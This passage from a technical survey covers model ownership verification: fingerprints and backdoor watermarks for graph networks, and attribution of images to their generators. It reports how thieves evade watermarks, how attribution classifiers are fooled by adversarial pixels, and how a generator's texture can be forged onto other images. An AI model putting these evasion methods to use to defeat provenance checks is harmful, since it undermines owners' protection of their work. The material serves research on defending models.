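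The queries are fairly hard to recognise. The graphs look realistic, the verifier generates new ones for each dispute, and 20 to 40 stationary points are enough to bring the AUC close to its maximum. But the verifier must send each graph twice, with and without the nudge. A thief who compared incoming queries might notice pairs of graphs that differ in one node's features, and could answer them differently.

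The remaining uncertainty is whether the method scales to longer embeddings. Embeddings had only eight numbers on 11 of the 14 datasets and at most 64 on the others, compared with 256 in GrOVe's tests. The time needed to find each stationary point grows more with embedding length than with graph size, because the search can be limited to a single node's neighbourhood.

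## Identifying a graph network from its predictions alone

The thief decides what a stolen model's service returns. In the extraction attack on embedding services, the thief's last step is to train a small classifier on the copied embeddings, and the thief can choose to return only that classifier's predictions to customers. The verifier then has output-only access, even if the target model's own customers receive embeddings.

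Zhou and colleagues argue that identifying a model from its predictions alone is more practical than inspecting it, because inspection requires the owner and the accused to hand over their models, whereas anyone can query a running service. They assume that the service returns class probabilities, which are one number per label for each node, adding up to 1. According to *Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints*, existing fingerprints for graph networks need either embeddings or detailed knowledge of the theft. Some suspect models do return embeddings, and Nandakumar and Chakrabarti built COPYCOP for those.

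Class probabilities reveal much less about a model's origin than embeddings do. A network with 256 hidden units gives each node an embedding of 256 numbers. On PubMed, which has three labels, it gives each node only three probabilities, and any two of them determine the third. Training also pulls the probabilities of all competent models toward the same correct labels, but it does not pull their embeddings together. An owner can either search for unusual graphs on which surrogates and independent models still give different predictions, or extract more evidence from predictions on ordinary nodes.

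### GNNFingers: graphs designed to expose a copy

You, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *GNNFingers*, search for unusual graphs. The owner trains shadow models, some of them surrogates and the rest unrelated to the target, and feeds the same set of graphs to all of them. The owner then joins each model's answers into one long vector and trains a classifier to separate the surrogates' vectors from the others. The graphs change too. The owner adjusts their node features and edges to push the answers of the two groups further apart. In symbols, a search of this kind minimises

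$$-\sum_{s \in S} \log V\bigl(s(\mathcal{G})\bigr) - \sum_{r \in R} \log\Bigl(1 - V\bigl(r(\mathcal{G})\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where S is the group of surrogates, R the group of independent models, $s(\mathcal{G})$ the vector of answers that model s gives on the graphs $\mathcal{G}$, and V the classifier's estimate of the probability that a model is a surrogate. The sum falls when V is high for surrogates and low for independent models. The owner can lower it by improving V or by improving the graphs.

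A search can adjust node features in small steps along the gradient. An edge is either present or absent, so the search instead uses the gradient to rank possible edge changes by how much each seems likely to help, then adds or deletes the few top-ranked edges. The ranking is only approximate, because the gradient describes tiny changes and flipping an edge is a large one.

The aim resembles that of Lukas and colleagues, who looked for images on which surrogates agree with the target and independent models don't. They counted matching labels, whereas GNNFingers trains a classifier to read the answers. (*MetaV*, an earlier fingerprint from two of the same researchers, also used a trained verifier and was meant to work for any task.) The classifier accepts any list of numbers, so the suspect doesn't have to output labels at all. You and colleagues applied the method to four tasks, and the recipe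 has to change with what each task's network takes in and returns. Suppose the fingerprint has ten graphs, or ten pairs of graphs, with 20 nodes in each graph, and that classification uses three labels:

| Task | What the network does | What the owner designs | Numbers the suspect returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification | Labels a whole graph, such as a molecule | Separate graphs | 30 |
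| Graph matching | Scores how similar two graphs are | Pairs of graphs | 10 |
| Node classification | Labels each node in a graph | Graphs with many nodes to read | 600 |
| Link prediction | Estimates whether an edge joins two nodes | Graphs, plus the pairs of nodes to ask about | Up to 1,900 |

In graph classification, the owner can tune each graph without affecting the others. In graph matching, the score depends on both graphs, so the owner has to tune them together. Node classification gives far more evidence per graph, but a change meant for one node also alters the answers for its neighbours. Link prediction is the most unusual case because edges are both the input and what the network predicts, so deleting the edge between two nodes changes both the input and the correct answer.

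In tests on 200 suspect models in graph and node classification, GNNFingers (You et al.) caught every surrogate and cleared every unrelated model. This is a strong result, but 200 models are too few to establish a very low error rate. If half of them were unrelated to the target, clearing all 100 would still be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. A trained classifier also does best on stolen models that resemble those in its training data, so the result depends on how well the shadow surrogates represent a real thief's model.

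### GrOVe on class probabilities

Zhou and colleagues began with ordinary nodes. They adapted GrOVe to output-only access by replacing the embeddings with class probabilities, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

They used five datasets: three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), DBLP and an Amazon product network. They gave 30% of the nodes to the target and the independent models, 30% to the owner's shadow surrogates, 30% to the thief and 10% to testing, and removed every edge between the four parts. The targets were two-layer GCN, GAT or GraphSAGE networks.

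Zhou and colleagues removed the three conditions that had favoured GrOVe in its published tests, separately and together: shared query data, a matching number of layers and a familiar architecture. They broke the match in layers by giving the suspect models three layers, and made the architecture unfamiliar by using GIN or SGC networks, which the classifier had not been trained on. SGC is a simplified GCN without the non-linear step between layers.

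They also ran the original GrOVe, on embeddings, in the same settings. These are the shares of suspects that each version judged correctly, where 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Dataset | Probabilities, all conditions met | Probabilities, none met | Embeddings, all conditions met | Embeddings, none met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| CiteSeer | 61% | 50% | 96% | 80% |
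| Amazon | 50% | 63% | 100% | 81% |
| DBLP | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 50% | 49% | 100% | 98% |

Using class probabilities instead of embeddings, GrOVe performed close to chance on four of the five datasets even when all the conditions held. Most of the failure therefore comes from losing the embeddings rather than from removing those conditions.

On DBLP and PubMed, the classifier scored 50% because it missed every surrogate and flagged almost no independent models, not because it guessed at random. An owner relying on it there would never win a case. The mixed results look all-or-nothing. On Cora, with unfamiliar architectures, the average miss rate was 33% with a standard deviation of 58 points, which is what would result if the method caught every surrogate of two target architectures and missed every surrogate of the third.

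The embedding version has the opposite weakness. When none of the conditions were met, it falsely accused 38% of independent models on Amazon, 23% on CiteSeer and 18% on Cora, whereas Waheed and colleagues had reported at most 3.4%. On Amazon, removing any single condition lowered accuracy by less than a point, but changing the number of layers and the architecture together lowered it by 16 points. These tests used only about a dozen suspects per target, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that GrOVe's low false positive rate depends on knowing a lot about the thief.

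### Backdoor watermarks and the thief who avoids them

Some owners instead add a signal to the model on purpose. To add a backdoor watermark, the owner trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a secret pattern, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same wrong answer. Xu, Koffas, Ersoy and Picek developed a version for graph networks in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They reported that it verified ownership with up to 99% probability and withstood a model extraction attack.

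Zhou and colleagues reproduced it on Cora and CiteSeer. They picked 15% of the target's training nodes, set 35 features of each to a fixed value and gave them the label of the rarest class. To test a suspect, they put the same pattern on 10% of the test nodes and measured how often the suspect gave the rare label. The threshold for calling it stolen was about 50% and varied slightly between architectures.

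The training was transductive, which means that the network trains and runs on the same graph. A network needs the surrounding graph to classify any of its nodes, so a thief who queries the target has to submit a graph too. Zhou and colleagues ran the extraction twice, once on the graph that contained the marked nodes and once on the original graph without them. The surrogates gave the rare label to marked test nodes this often:

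| Dataset and architecture | Thief's graph contains the marked nodes | Thief's graph does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Cora, GAT | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 98.3% | 7.0% |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 97.6% | 7.4% |
| CiteSeer, GraphSAGE | 98.8% | 5.7% |

The watermark is obvious if the thief uses a graph that includes the marked nodes, and absent otherwise. The thief loses nothing by leaving them out, since the surrogates were about equally accurate on ordinary nodes in both cases. To detect the watermark, the owner would have to publish the marked graph and hope that the thief used it.

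This probably reconciles the two papers. The watermark survives extraction when the thief's queries include the marked nodes, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed. A thief who queries with other data never sees the behaviour that the watermark adds. PreGIP, the watermark on random graphs, has the same weakness. This doesn't affect the use of backdoors to test for copied weights, because a copy of the weights includes the backdoor.

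In *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection*, Downer, Shi and colleagues (2025) raise other objections to backdoors. They argue that misclassifications are ambiguous evidence of ownership, since models also make mistakes for ordinary reasons. They also object that backdoors rely on manipulated training data, and that someone else can disrupt them by poisoning the data. Their own method does not alter the data, but trains the network so that explanations of its predictions follow a statistically unusual pattern. They proved that finding this watermark is NP-hard (roughly, no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case), even for someone who knows the method, and reported that the watermark withstands fine-tuning and pruning.

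### Judging the whole model at once

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a watermark confined to special nodes always depends on the thief's graph, so they returned to fingerprints. They thought GrOVe failed because it judges one node at a time. Surrogates and independent models can look alike on any single node and still differ in their overall behaviour.

A toy case shows how. Four papers are each about biology or physics, and the models give these probabilities for biology:

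| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Surrogate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Independent model | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Both suspects differ from the target by 0.1 on two papers and match it exactly on the other two. A classifier that receives one difference at a time, with no label for the paper it came from, gets the same four numbers for both suspects and can't tell them apart. But the surrogate has copied the target's low confidence on papers 2 and 4, while the independent model is more confident on both. A classifier with a fixed input position for each paper can learn that papers 2 and 4 distinguish surrogates from independent models.

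To make an input for the new classifier, the owner runs a model on all of the target's training nodes and joins the class probabilities into a single vector, so each model gives one example. For PubMed, with 30% of the nodes in the training set, the vector has about 17,700 numbers. The classifier is a small network with two hidden layers. It classifies the model as a whole, so there is no vote over nodes.

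Each model supplies only one training example, whereas GrOVe gets one from every node, so the owner needs many more shadow models. Zhou and colleagues trained 60 independent models and 60 surrogates to train the classifier. To make the cases hard, they gave the independent models the target's training data and settings, which makes them resemble it, and extracted the surrogates with data the target had never trained on, which makes them resemble it less. With 120 examples and thousands of inputs, a classifier could easily memorise its training set. There was little sign of this, since going from 30 to 150 shadow models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Training the classifier took 15 to 53 seconds and checking one suspect took less than half a second, though the owner has to train the shadow models first.

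Judging each suspect model as a whole fixed most of the problem without any change to the target. When the thief's graph was separate from the target's, the classifier was right about all or nearly all suspects on every dataset except Amazon, where its accuracy fell to about 94% in the hardest setting. It did less well on unfamiliar architectures in transductive tests, where all the models learn from the same graph and are therefore more alike. On PubMed, it caught all the surrogates but also flagged about half of the independent models, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. On DBLP, it flagged about 30% of the independent models in the hardest setting.

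When the thief's graph was separate, the independent models had trained on the nodes that the classifier later examined, and the surrogates hadn't. A classifier could separate the two groups by recognising models that had trained on those nodes, and it would then wrongly flag an honest competitor's model that had trained on something else. Zhou and colleagues ran a further test that bears on this, using independent models trained on a random 30% of each graph. The false positive rate stayed at zero in most settings and below 4% everywhere except PubMed. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because about a third of the randomly chosen nodes would also have been in the target's training set, and the test used the full method, with the altered training data described next.

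### Flipping the same features on every node

To separate the remaining cases, Zhou and colleagues altered the target with a step they call masking. Before training, the owner picks a random subset of the node features and flips them on every node, leaving the labels unchanged.

Flipping reaches a surrogate because it changes the target's answers to ordinary queries. Suppose a network decides whether papers are about biology from two features, whether the paper mentions cells and whether it mentions genes. An ordinary model learns the score 2 × cell + gene and answers "biology" above 1.5. The owner flips the gene feature in the training data, so that 1 now means that genes are absent. The target learns to treat a 0 there as a sign of biology, and its score becomes 2 × cell + 1 − gene. Customers send normal papers, which nobody has flipped:

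| Paper mentions | Ordinary model's score | Target's score | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and genes | 3 | 2 | Biology |
| Cells only | 2 | 3 | Biology |
| Genes only | 1 | 0 | Not biology |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | Not biology |

The target predicts the right label in every row, but its confidence moves the wrong way whenever a paper mentions genes. A thief can avoid marked nodes by choosing different queries, but not this reversal, because every answer reflects it. A surrogate trained on the target's scores learns the reversed influence of genes, whereas an independent model trained on ordinary data doesn't.

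The two toy models give identical labels, so if the service returned only labels, neither the thief nor the verifier would see any difference between them. Zhou and colleagues assume that both services return probabilities, and a thief who discarded the probabilities and trained on labels alone might lose much of the signal. Shen and colleagues designed CITED to work from labels as well as embeddings.

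Flipping more features strengthens the signal but lowers the target's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tried flipping from 5% to 60% of the features and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 5%. They call a loss of up to 5% marginal, but whether it is depends on the owner. Cao and colleagues treated a 0.5% loss as worth avoiding in an image classifier, and 5% could wipe out a company's lead over a competitor. The loss is no larger because graph networks rely heavily on the connections between nodes, which flipping doesn't change. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues don't expect this part of the method to transfer easily to other kinds of network.

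Within the 5% budget, verification accuracy in the difficult transductive tests rose to 100% on Cora and CiteSeer and to about 98% on DBLP and Amazon, but only to 92% on PubMed. The tests had equal numbers of surrogates and independent models, and the classifier missed no surrogates on PubMed, so 92% accuracy means it wrongly flagged about one independent model in six as a surrogate. These errors came from comparing GraphSAGE targets with suspect models of other architectures. Zhou and colleagues suspect that PubMed has too few features (500, against 1,433 for Cora), so an owner has to flip a larger share of them to affect the model's behaviour. Flipping about 40% removed the errors but lowered the target's accuracy by 10%.

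Zhou and colleagues call the result an enriched fingerprint. Strictly, feature flipping is a watermark, because the owner deliberately puts a signal into the model, though the signal is spread over all of the target's behaviour instead of a few nodes. The classifier without flipping is an intrinsic fingerprint, which an owner can build for a model that is already in use, whereas flipping has to happen before training. Flipping also marks any model trained on the flipped data, so an owner who released that dataset could end up accusing people who had never queried the target.

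### Attempts to escape

Zhou and colleagues tried three of the alterations that Waheed and colleagues had used against GrOVe, with enough features flipped to cost the target about 5% of its accuracy:

| Alteration to the surrogate | Effect on verification accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all its weights on new data | Changed by less than one percentage point in every setting |
| Extracting a second model from it | Fell by at most 0.1 points, and sometimes rose slightly |
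| Removing 10–50% of its weights at random, until its own accuracy had fallen by 10% | Almost no effect, except a drop of about five points on Amazon once 20% of the weights were gone |

The pruning result is better than GrOVe's, because GrOVe needed pruned surrogates in its training data to handle pruning and this classifier did not. In the fine-tuning and second-extraction tests, the false accusation rate on PubMed stayed at about 15–17% in the difficult settings. That isn't surprising, since altering a surrogate doesn't protect an innocent party from being accused.

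The alterations in the table are general-purpose and do not target the flipped features. Zhou and colleagues also tested a thief who knows how the verifier works and trains the surrogate to fool it. A thief who had the verifier's classifier but not the nodes used for testing escaped at most 4.2% of the time. A thief who had both escaped between 47% and 100% of the time, and almost always when the surrogate had a familiar architecture.

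They consider the second attack unrealistic, because a trusted verifier has no reason to release either the classifier or the nodes. They add that anyone who knew the nodes could defeat any classifier by giving arbitrary answers when queried on them. The nodes must therefore stay secret, but they are the target's own training data. If a company trains on a private customer graph, a thief may never learn which nodes it used. Cora, PubMed and the other datasets in these experiments are public. An owner who trained on a public graph would have to assume that the thief also has it and could recognise a verifier who submits thousands of its nodes at once.

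## Identifying an image generator from the images it makes

To test a graph network, the verifier has to send it chosen nodes, and the thief may notice. People post, sell and print the pictures that image generators make. If every generator leaves a recognisable trace in its pictures, an owner could collect a suspect's pictures from the web and examine them without contacting the service. Such a trace is called an intrinsic fingerprint because it arises by accident, unlike the identifiers that some owners write into a generator's weights. Attribution is the task of identifying which generator made an image.

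### Averaging away the picture

In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) took the idea from camera forensics. Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern on every photo the camera takes. A GAN passes every image through the same long series of filters, which might also leave a pattern.

To find it, they ran a denoising filter f over each image $X_i$ to estimate the picture's content, and subtracted the result. They assumed that what remains, the residual $R_i$, is a fixed pattern F plus random noise $W_i$, and estimated F by averaging:

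$$R_i = X_i - f(X_i) = F + W_i, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

Averaging N images shrinks the random part by a factor of $\sqrt N$ and leaves the pattern F unchanged. Suppose F shifts a pixel by one brightness level and the random part is typically ten levels. The pattern can't be seen in one image, but averaging 512 images cuts the random part to about 0.44 levels, which is small enough for the pattern to show.

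Marra and colleagues tested a new image by correlating its residual with the stored pattern. For two GANs, one that turns oranges into apples and one that makes kitchens, the AUCs for separating matching from non-matching correlations were 0.990 and 0.998, respectively. They then tried 20 GAN image sources and two real cameras, using 512 images from each to estimate its pattern and 488 for testing. The method identified the right source for 90.3% of images.

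Most of the errors came from StarGAN, where five of the 20 "sources" were one set of weights with five different instructions (black hair, blond hair, brown hair, male, smiling). The method had trouble with "male" and "smiling", as expected if the trace depends only on the weights, but it told the three hair colours apart almost perfectly. Either the trace also depends on the instruction, or some of the picture's content gets past the filter. Marra and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning gives a GAN a new fingerprint, which matters to an owner whose model a thief has fine-tuned.

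### A classifier that names the GAN

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, replaced the hand-made filter with a neural network trained on images labelled by source, with real photographs as one more source. The network turns an image x into a vector $\phi(x)$ of 512 numbers, and its last layer holds a vector $w_y$ of the same length for each source y. The score for source y is essentially the dot product $\phi(x) \cdot w_y$, and the predicted source is the one with the highest score. They call $\phi(x)$ the image's fingerprint and $w_y$ the model's fingerprint.

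They then varied one thing at a time between the GANs, training the classifier on 100,000 images per source and testing it on 10,000. One set of GANs made faces and another made bedrooms. For comparison, they ran the averaging method on the same images. These are the shares of images for which each method named the right source:

| What differed between the GANs | Classifier, faces | Classifier, bedrooms | Averaging, faces | Averaging, bedrooms |
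|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (four designs) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 86.6% | 67.8% |
| Training images | 99.5% | 97.7% | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| Random seed only (ten GANs) | 99.1% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 69.7% |

In the second experiment, the training sets differed from a base set of 100,000 images by from one image to all of them, and the amount of overlap did not affect how well the GANs could be told apart. Yu and colleagues explain that a single different image changes one training step, after which the two networks develop different weights. Two GANs trained on the same data with the same seed could not be told apart, as expected.

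The seed experiment is the closest match to the hard case for ownership, in which two companies train the same architecture on the same data. The classifier told such models apart almost every time. However, it was trained on 100,000 images from each of them, so the result doesn't show how it would classify images from an independent model that was absent from its training data.

Yu and colleagues also checked that the classifier wasn't relying only on visible flaws. On the 10% of generated images that looked most like real photographs, its accuracy was 99.9% for faces and 98.2% for bedrooms. Given only a 24-by-24-pixel patch of a 128-by-128 image, it was 99.2% accurate on faces and 88.4% on bedrooms.

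The trace was easy to damage, though. Adding random noise to the face images cut the classifier's accuracy to 9.1%, and JPEG compression cut it to 8.8%, about the same as guessing among 11 sources. Training the classifier further on noisy or compressed images raised its accuracy to 93.0% and 88.0% respectively, but this assumes the verifier knows which kind of damage to expect.

They proposed querying several commercial services, labelling the images by service and training the classifier on them. A verifier could then test whether a service really runs a given model by checking whether the classifier assigns most of the service's images to that model, which comes close to an ownership test.

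### Sets of images

In *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints*, Song and AbdAlmageed (2022) trained a network to compute one fingerprint from a set of images, because a verifier who suspects a service will usually have many of its images. Training pulls together the fingerprints of sets from the same model and pushes apart those from different models. The fingerprints became stable at about 300 images per set.

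They also asked whether generators other than GANs leave traces. They trained 23 models, including variational autoencoders (which learn to compress and rebuild images) and early relatives of today's diffusion models, on the same face photographs, prepared the same way. Their method identified the right source 93.1% of the time on a collection of four GANs, but only 73.8% on the broader collection. Yu and colleagues' classifier scored 85.6% and 71.2%, well below the 99% reported in its own paper. The gap between the two methods on the broader collection is much smaller than the variation between test rounds, so it is weak evidence about which is better. Both methods did worse on the broader collection, which suggests that the near-perfect scores of 2018 were partly due to the small number of sources.

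### Dozens of modern generators

More recent results are much better. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) cut each image into 64 by 64 pixel patches, run a small network on each and average the scores. They tested this on two collections, DRAGON and OpenFake. DRAGON has images from 25 recent generators, all made from the same captions with default settings, and about ten of the generators share one autoencoder (the latent decoder and its matching encoder). OpenFake has images from 27 open and commercial generators, collected in the wild in many sizes and with unknown settings. The method identified the right generator for 98.9% of DRAGON images and 95.0% of OpenFake images. The best of four earlier methods reached 62.0% and 57.3%, even though it also had the text prompts.

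Much of the improvement comes from voting across patches. In a smaller test on 20 of the DRAGON generators, a network that processed whole images was right 51.7% of the time. A network that processed 64-pixel patches was right 86.9% of the time from a single patch and 98.6% of the time when it combined all 256 patches of a typical image. The patch network also needed only 750 training images per generator, compared with 100,000 for the 2018 classifier.

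An owner may not have even 750 images from every candidate generator. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model Generated This Image?*, trained a detector for a single generator from a few of its images, without access to the generator itself. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, instead keep a database with a few images from each generator and give a new image the label of the most similar one. They first reduce each image to its finest variations in brightness by making a pixel black in each colour channel if its value is a multiple of 8 and white otherwise.

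On a collection of eight generators plus real photographs, the lookup was right 40.4% of the time with one image per generator and 54.0% with ten, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely by generator. With ten images each, the lookup found the right source for 98.5% of images from BigGAN, the only GAN, but for only 13.1% of those from Wukong and 23.6% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, two similar diffusion models. Livne and colleagues reached 52.0% and 72.4% under the same protocol by reusing their network and retraining only its last layer. Adding a new generator to the list is therefore quick, but with only a handful of images the answer is wrong too often to support an accusation.

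High scores on a fixed collection may also overstate how well a method works. In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attribution datasets are too small, dated and narrow in subject matter to support methods that generalise.

### What the classifiers respond to

Livne and colleagues tested directly which part of an image gives the generator away. When they filtered out the low frequencies, which hold most of the visible picture, accuracy survived. It collapsed when they filtered out the high frequencies, the finest texture. They then moved the texture from one image to another:

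$$\tilde x = \mathrm{LPF}(x_h) + \alpha\,\mathrm{HPF}(x_d).$$

LPF keeps the low frequencies of a host image $x_h$, HPF keeps the high frequencies of an image $x_d$ from a donor generator, and α sets the strength of the donor's texture. The cutoff between low and high frequencies is at patterns that repeat every four pixels. As α grew, the network increasingly attributed the image to the donor, whether the host was a real photograph, an image from another generator or a plain grey field. Scrambling the donor's texture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels weakened the effect but did not remove it. The network therefore relies mostly on local texture and hardly at all on what the picture shows. The same method can be used for forgery, since anyone with images from a generator can add its texture to a picture it did not make.

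Images carry clues besides texture. *When Anonymity Breaks* (2026) reports that images from 22 text-to-image models form a separate cluster for each model in the space of a general image encoder, which is enough to identify the models behind anonymous leaderboards. *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributed images to 12 generators and found that the random seed of the starting noise is also highly detectable. The user can change this seed for every image, whereas the training seed in the GAN experiments permanently fixes the weights. A trace in an image therefore depends on both the model's weights and how somebody ran it. Livne and colleagues say they cannot separate the two, because DRAGON has one group of settings per generator and nobody knows the settings in OpenFake.

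### SPRINT: keeping the test secret

Anyone who can copy the classifier can use the copy to adjust an image's pixels slightly until the classifier names another generator. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked seven published attribution methods this way. The most accurate of the seven named the right source for 98.4% of images from 12 face generators. Their attack made it name a wrong source for every correctly named image they tried, and a source of the attacker's choosing for 99.3% of them.

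SPRINT prevents this by hiding what the verifier measures. A 256 by 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. For each generator j, the verifier uses a secret key to pick a set $S_j$ of 32 of these positions, then trains a network $R_j$ on that generator's images to output the values at those positions. For a new image x, the verifier computes the average squared error

$$e_j(x) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{s \in S_j}\bigl(R_j(x)_s - x_s\bigr)^2$$

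for every generator and names the one with the lowest error. An attacker can train similar networks, but without the key they learn the wrong positions.

Yao and Juarez explain that each network learns how its generator's pixels relate to one another, so it predicts the secret values less well on images from other sources. The network receives the whole image, including the secret pixels, so it may partly be learning to copy values from fixed positions, and doing so badly on unfamiliar images. Using the prediction error, SPRINT was right on 99.2% of images from the 12 face generators and 98.8% of images from six versions of one GAN, which differed only in the number of training images and in how the training altered those images to add variety.

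Attacks using guessed keys prevented 0.5% of images from being attributed to their true source in the first test and 0.8% in the second. The protection weakens as more of the key leaks. The attack succeeded on 1.2% of images when the attacker knew 8 of the 32 positions, 16% when the attacker knew 16, and 69% when the attacker knew all of them. The attacker in these tests couldn't submit altered images to the verifier and learn from the verdicts. All the generators made faces, and Yao and Juarez intend the method for a known set of generators rather than for the whole internet.

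SPRINT can also check a single claim, such as a provider's statement that it serves a particular model version. The verifier trains one network on that version and accepts an image if its error falls below a threshold that 95% of genuine images pass. On average, 2.2% of images from the five other versions also passed. Even this low rate matters when genuine images are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 images come from the claimed version, about 95 of them pass, along with about 218 of the other 9,900, so only 30% of the accepted images are genuine. A verifier with many images from one service can do better by judging them together.

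### Generators that are not on the list

Most of these accuracies come from closed-set tests, in which every image comes from a generator on the verifier's list. Outside such a test, the classifier still picks a generator from the list, even if the true one is missing. It might therefore attribute an image from an unknown company's independent model to the owner's model.

Livne and colleagues trained their network on 17 of the OpenFake generators and tested whether it could reject images from the other ten. They treated an image as unknown if the network's two highest scores were close. The network scored 0.875 on a combined measure of identifying known generators and rejecting unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. It was worst at rejecting images from fine-tuned variants of a generator in the training set, which it confidently attributed to the original generator.

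That error is useful for verifying ownership, because a fine-tuned copy ought to match the model it came from. But the match depends on which sources the classifier was trained to recognize. If the verifier adds the fine-tuned copy as a separate source, the same kind of network learns to tell the two apart, as it did for most of the related models in DRAGON. Attributing an image to model A therefore means only that A is the closest match among those sources.

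### Why naming the source does not prove theft

If the list is complete and the answer is right, the owner knows that the target made a certain image. *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023) describes the case where this helps most, in which someone steals the generator and uses it to make pictures. But a paying customer of the owner's service could have made the same pictures, with the same trace.

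Someone may also take a generator's images without taking the model. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) distinguishes people who pass off the images as their own work, people who use them to train another generator, and people who use them to train a model for some other task. Only the last two groups make a new model, and they don't need the target's weights to do it. An owner who finds the target's trace in the images on a suspect's website can't tell from the trace alone whether the suspect runs a stolen model or republishes images from elsewhere. Querying the suspect's service with fresh prompts would help, but the verifier would need access to that service.

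The opposite error, missing a stolen copy, is harder to fix. If a thief alters the stolen model, the most precise attribution methods treat the result as a new source. SPRINT rejected most images from versions of a GAN that differed only in training details. A provider's auditor wants this behavior, but an owner using SPRINT to look for a fine-tuned copy could wrongly clear the thief because of it. An ownership test needs a trace that differs between independent models but passes from a model to those derived from it.

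### Tracing a model's family

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, tested how far traces pass down. Their method, LineagePrint, starts from an encoder φ whose makers trained it only to tell real images from generated ones. It averages the encoder's output over the images in a set S, and keeps only the directions W in which generators differ most from each other relative to how much each generator's own images vary. The fingerprint of the set is then

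$$W^{\top}\bigl(\bar\phi_S - \bar\phi_P\bigr).$$

Here $\bar\phi_S$ is the average output for the set, and $\bar\phi_P$ is the average for a pool of other generated images that went through the same processing, such as the same website's compression, so that a shift common to all the images cancels out. The method assigns the set to the nearest registered fingerprint, or labels the source unseen if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from sets of images whose generators the verifier knows.

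With eight images per set, LineagePrint separated 29 unseen models from 12 registered ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 from a single image. At a threshold meant to misclassify 5% of sets from registered generators, it flagged 66% of sets from unseen models. It matched the other 34% to registered generators, though some of those matches were justified because 17 of the 29 unseen models were relatives of a registered one. The pool and calibration images also need the same processing as the images being tested. When they were unprocessed, the method wrongly classified registered generators as unseen 35% of the time instead of 2%.

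For the family tests, Chen, Tan and colleagues used relatives of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, two groups of generators with downloadable weights, and took the relationships from the models' own documentation. Among the older Stable Diffusion models, LineagePrint traced 551 of 576 sets from lightly altered descendants to the right base, but only 1 of 360 sets from models that somebody had heavily fine-tuned toward a style such as anime. Newer families gave a similar split:

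| Model | Base model | Relationship | Sets traced to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-XL | SDXL | Light fine-tune | 100% |
| Animagine-XL-3.1 | SDXL | Heavy fine-tune | 0% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | FLUX.1-dev | Distilled | 96% |
| AWPortrait-FL | FLUX.1-dev | Fine-tune | 4% |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | FLUX.1-dev | Variant | 0% |
| SD3.5-medium | SD3.5-large | Sibling | 96% |
| SD3.5-large-turbo | SD3.5-large | Distilled | 1% |

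This partly answers the question Marra and colleagues left open in 2018. The trace usually survives light fine-tuning but usually disappears after heavy fine-tuning. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, is the closest test in the table to model extraction, and the two distilled models gave opposite results. None of the tests used a surrogate that a thief had built from a service's answers.

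The verifier does better with a looser test, which checks whether a set of images lies close enough to one particular base model instead of finding the nearest one. For 25 known relatives, this test gave an AUC of 0.92. Playground v2 has the same architecture and autoencoder as SDXL, but its makers trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint lies as far from SDXL's as from those of older Stable Diffusion models. An ownership test should give this result for an independent model, which is some reassurance for honest developers, though Playground v2 is only one case.

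A thief can mislead LineagePrint by simpler means than heavy fine-tuning. When Chen, Tan and colleagues made images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but used the latent decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint assigned all 24 sets to 2.1. When they ran SDXL at 512 pixels, a lower resolution than usual, it no longer traced any of the sets to SDXL. Registering FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-large at lower resolutions as well fixed most of the errors for their relatives, so an owner can prepare by registering images at every plausible size. Newer families were less sensitive to the autoencoder. After a pass through another family's autoencoder, LineagePrint still assigned 19 to 24 of 24 sets from SDXL, FLUX.1 and SD3.5 to the right family.

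A verifier who can query the suspect model can also look for signs that somebody fine-tuned it from an existing model, as Ha, Ding and colleagues (2026) do in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*. The code they published in 2025 generates 3,000 images with each of nine models, eight base models and one fine-tuned model, then uses features of the images to compute the distances between the models.

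*DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies an image's source using the candidate models' own weights. The team found that a model's autoencoder reveals only its family, because close relatives often share one. To tell relatives apart, they add noise to the image's latent and check which candidate predicts the noise best. Together, the two steps identified the right source 89.1% of the time in a test with 24 models from six families plus images from unknown sources. Weights aren't always necessary, since the patch network of Livne and colleagues used only images to tell apart many models that share an autoencoder, but its training had covered every one of those models.

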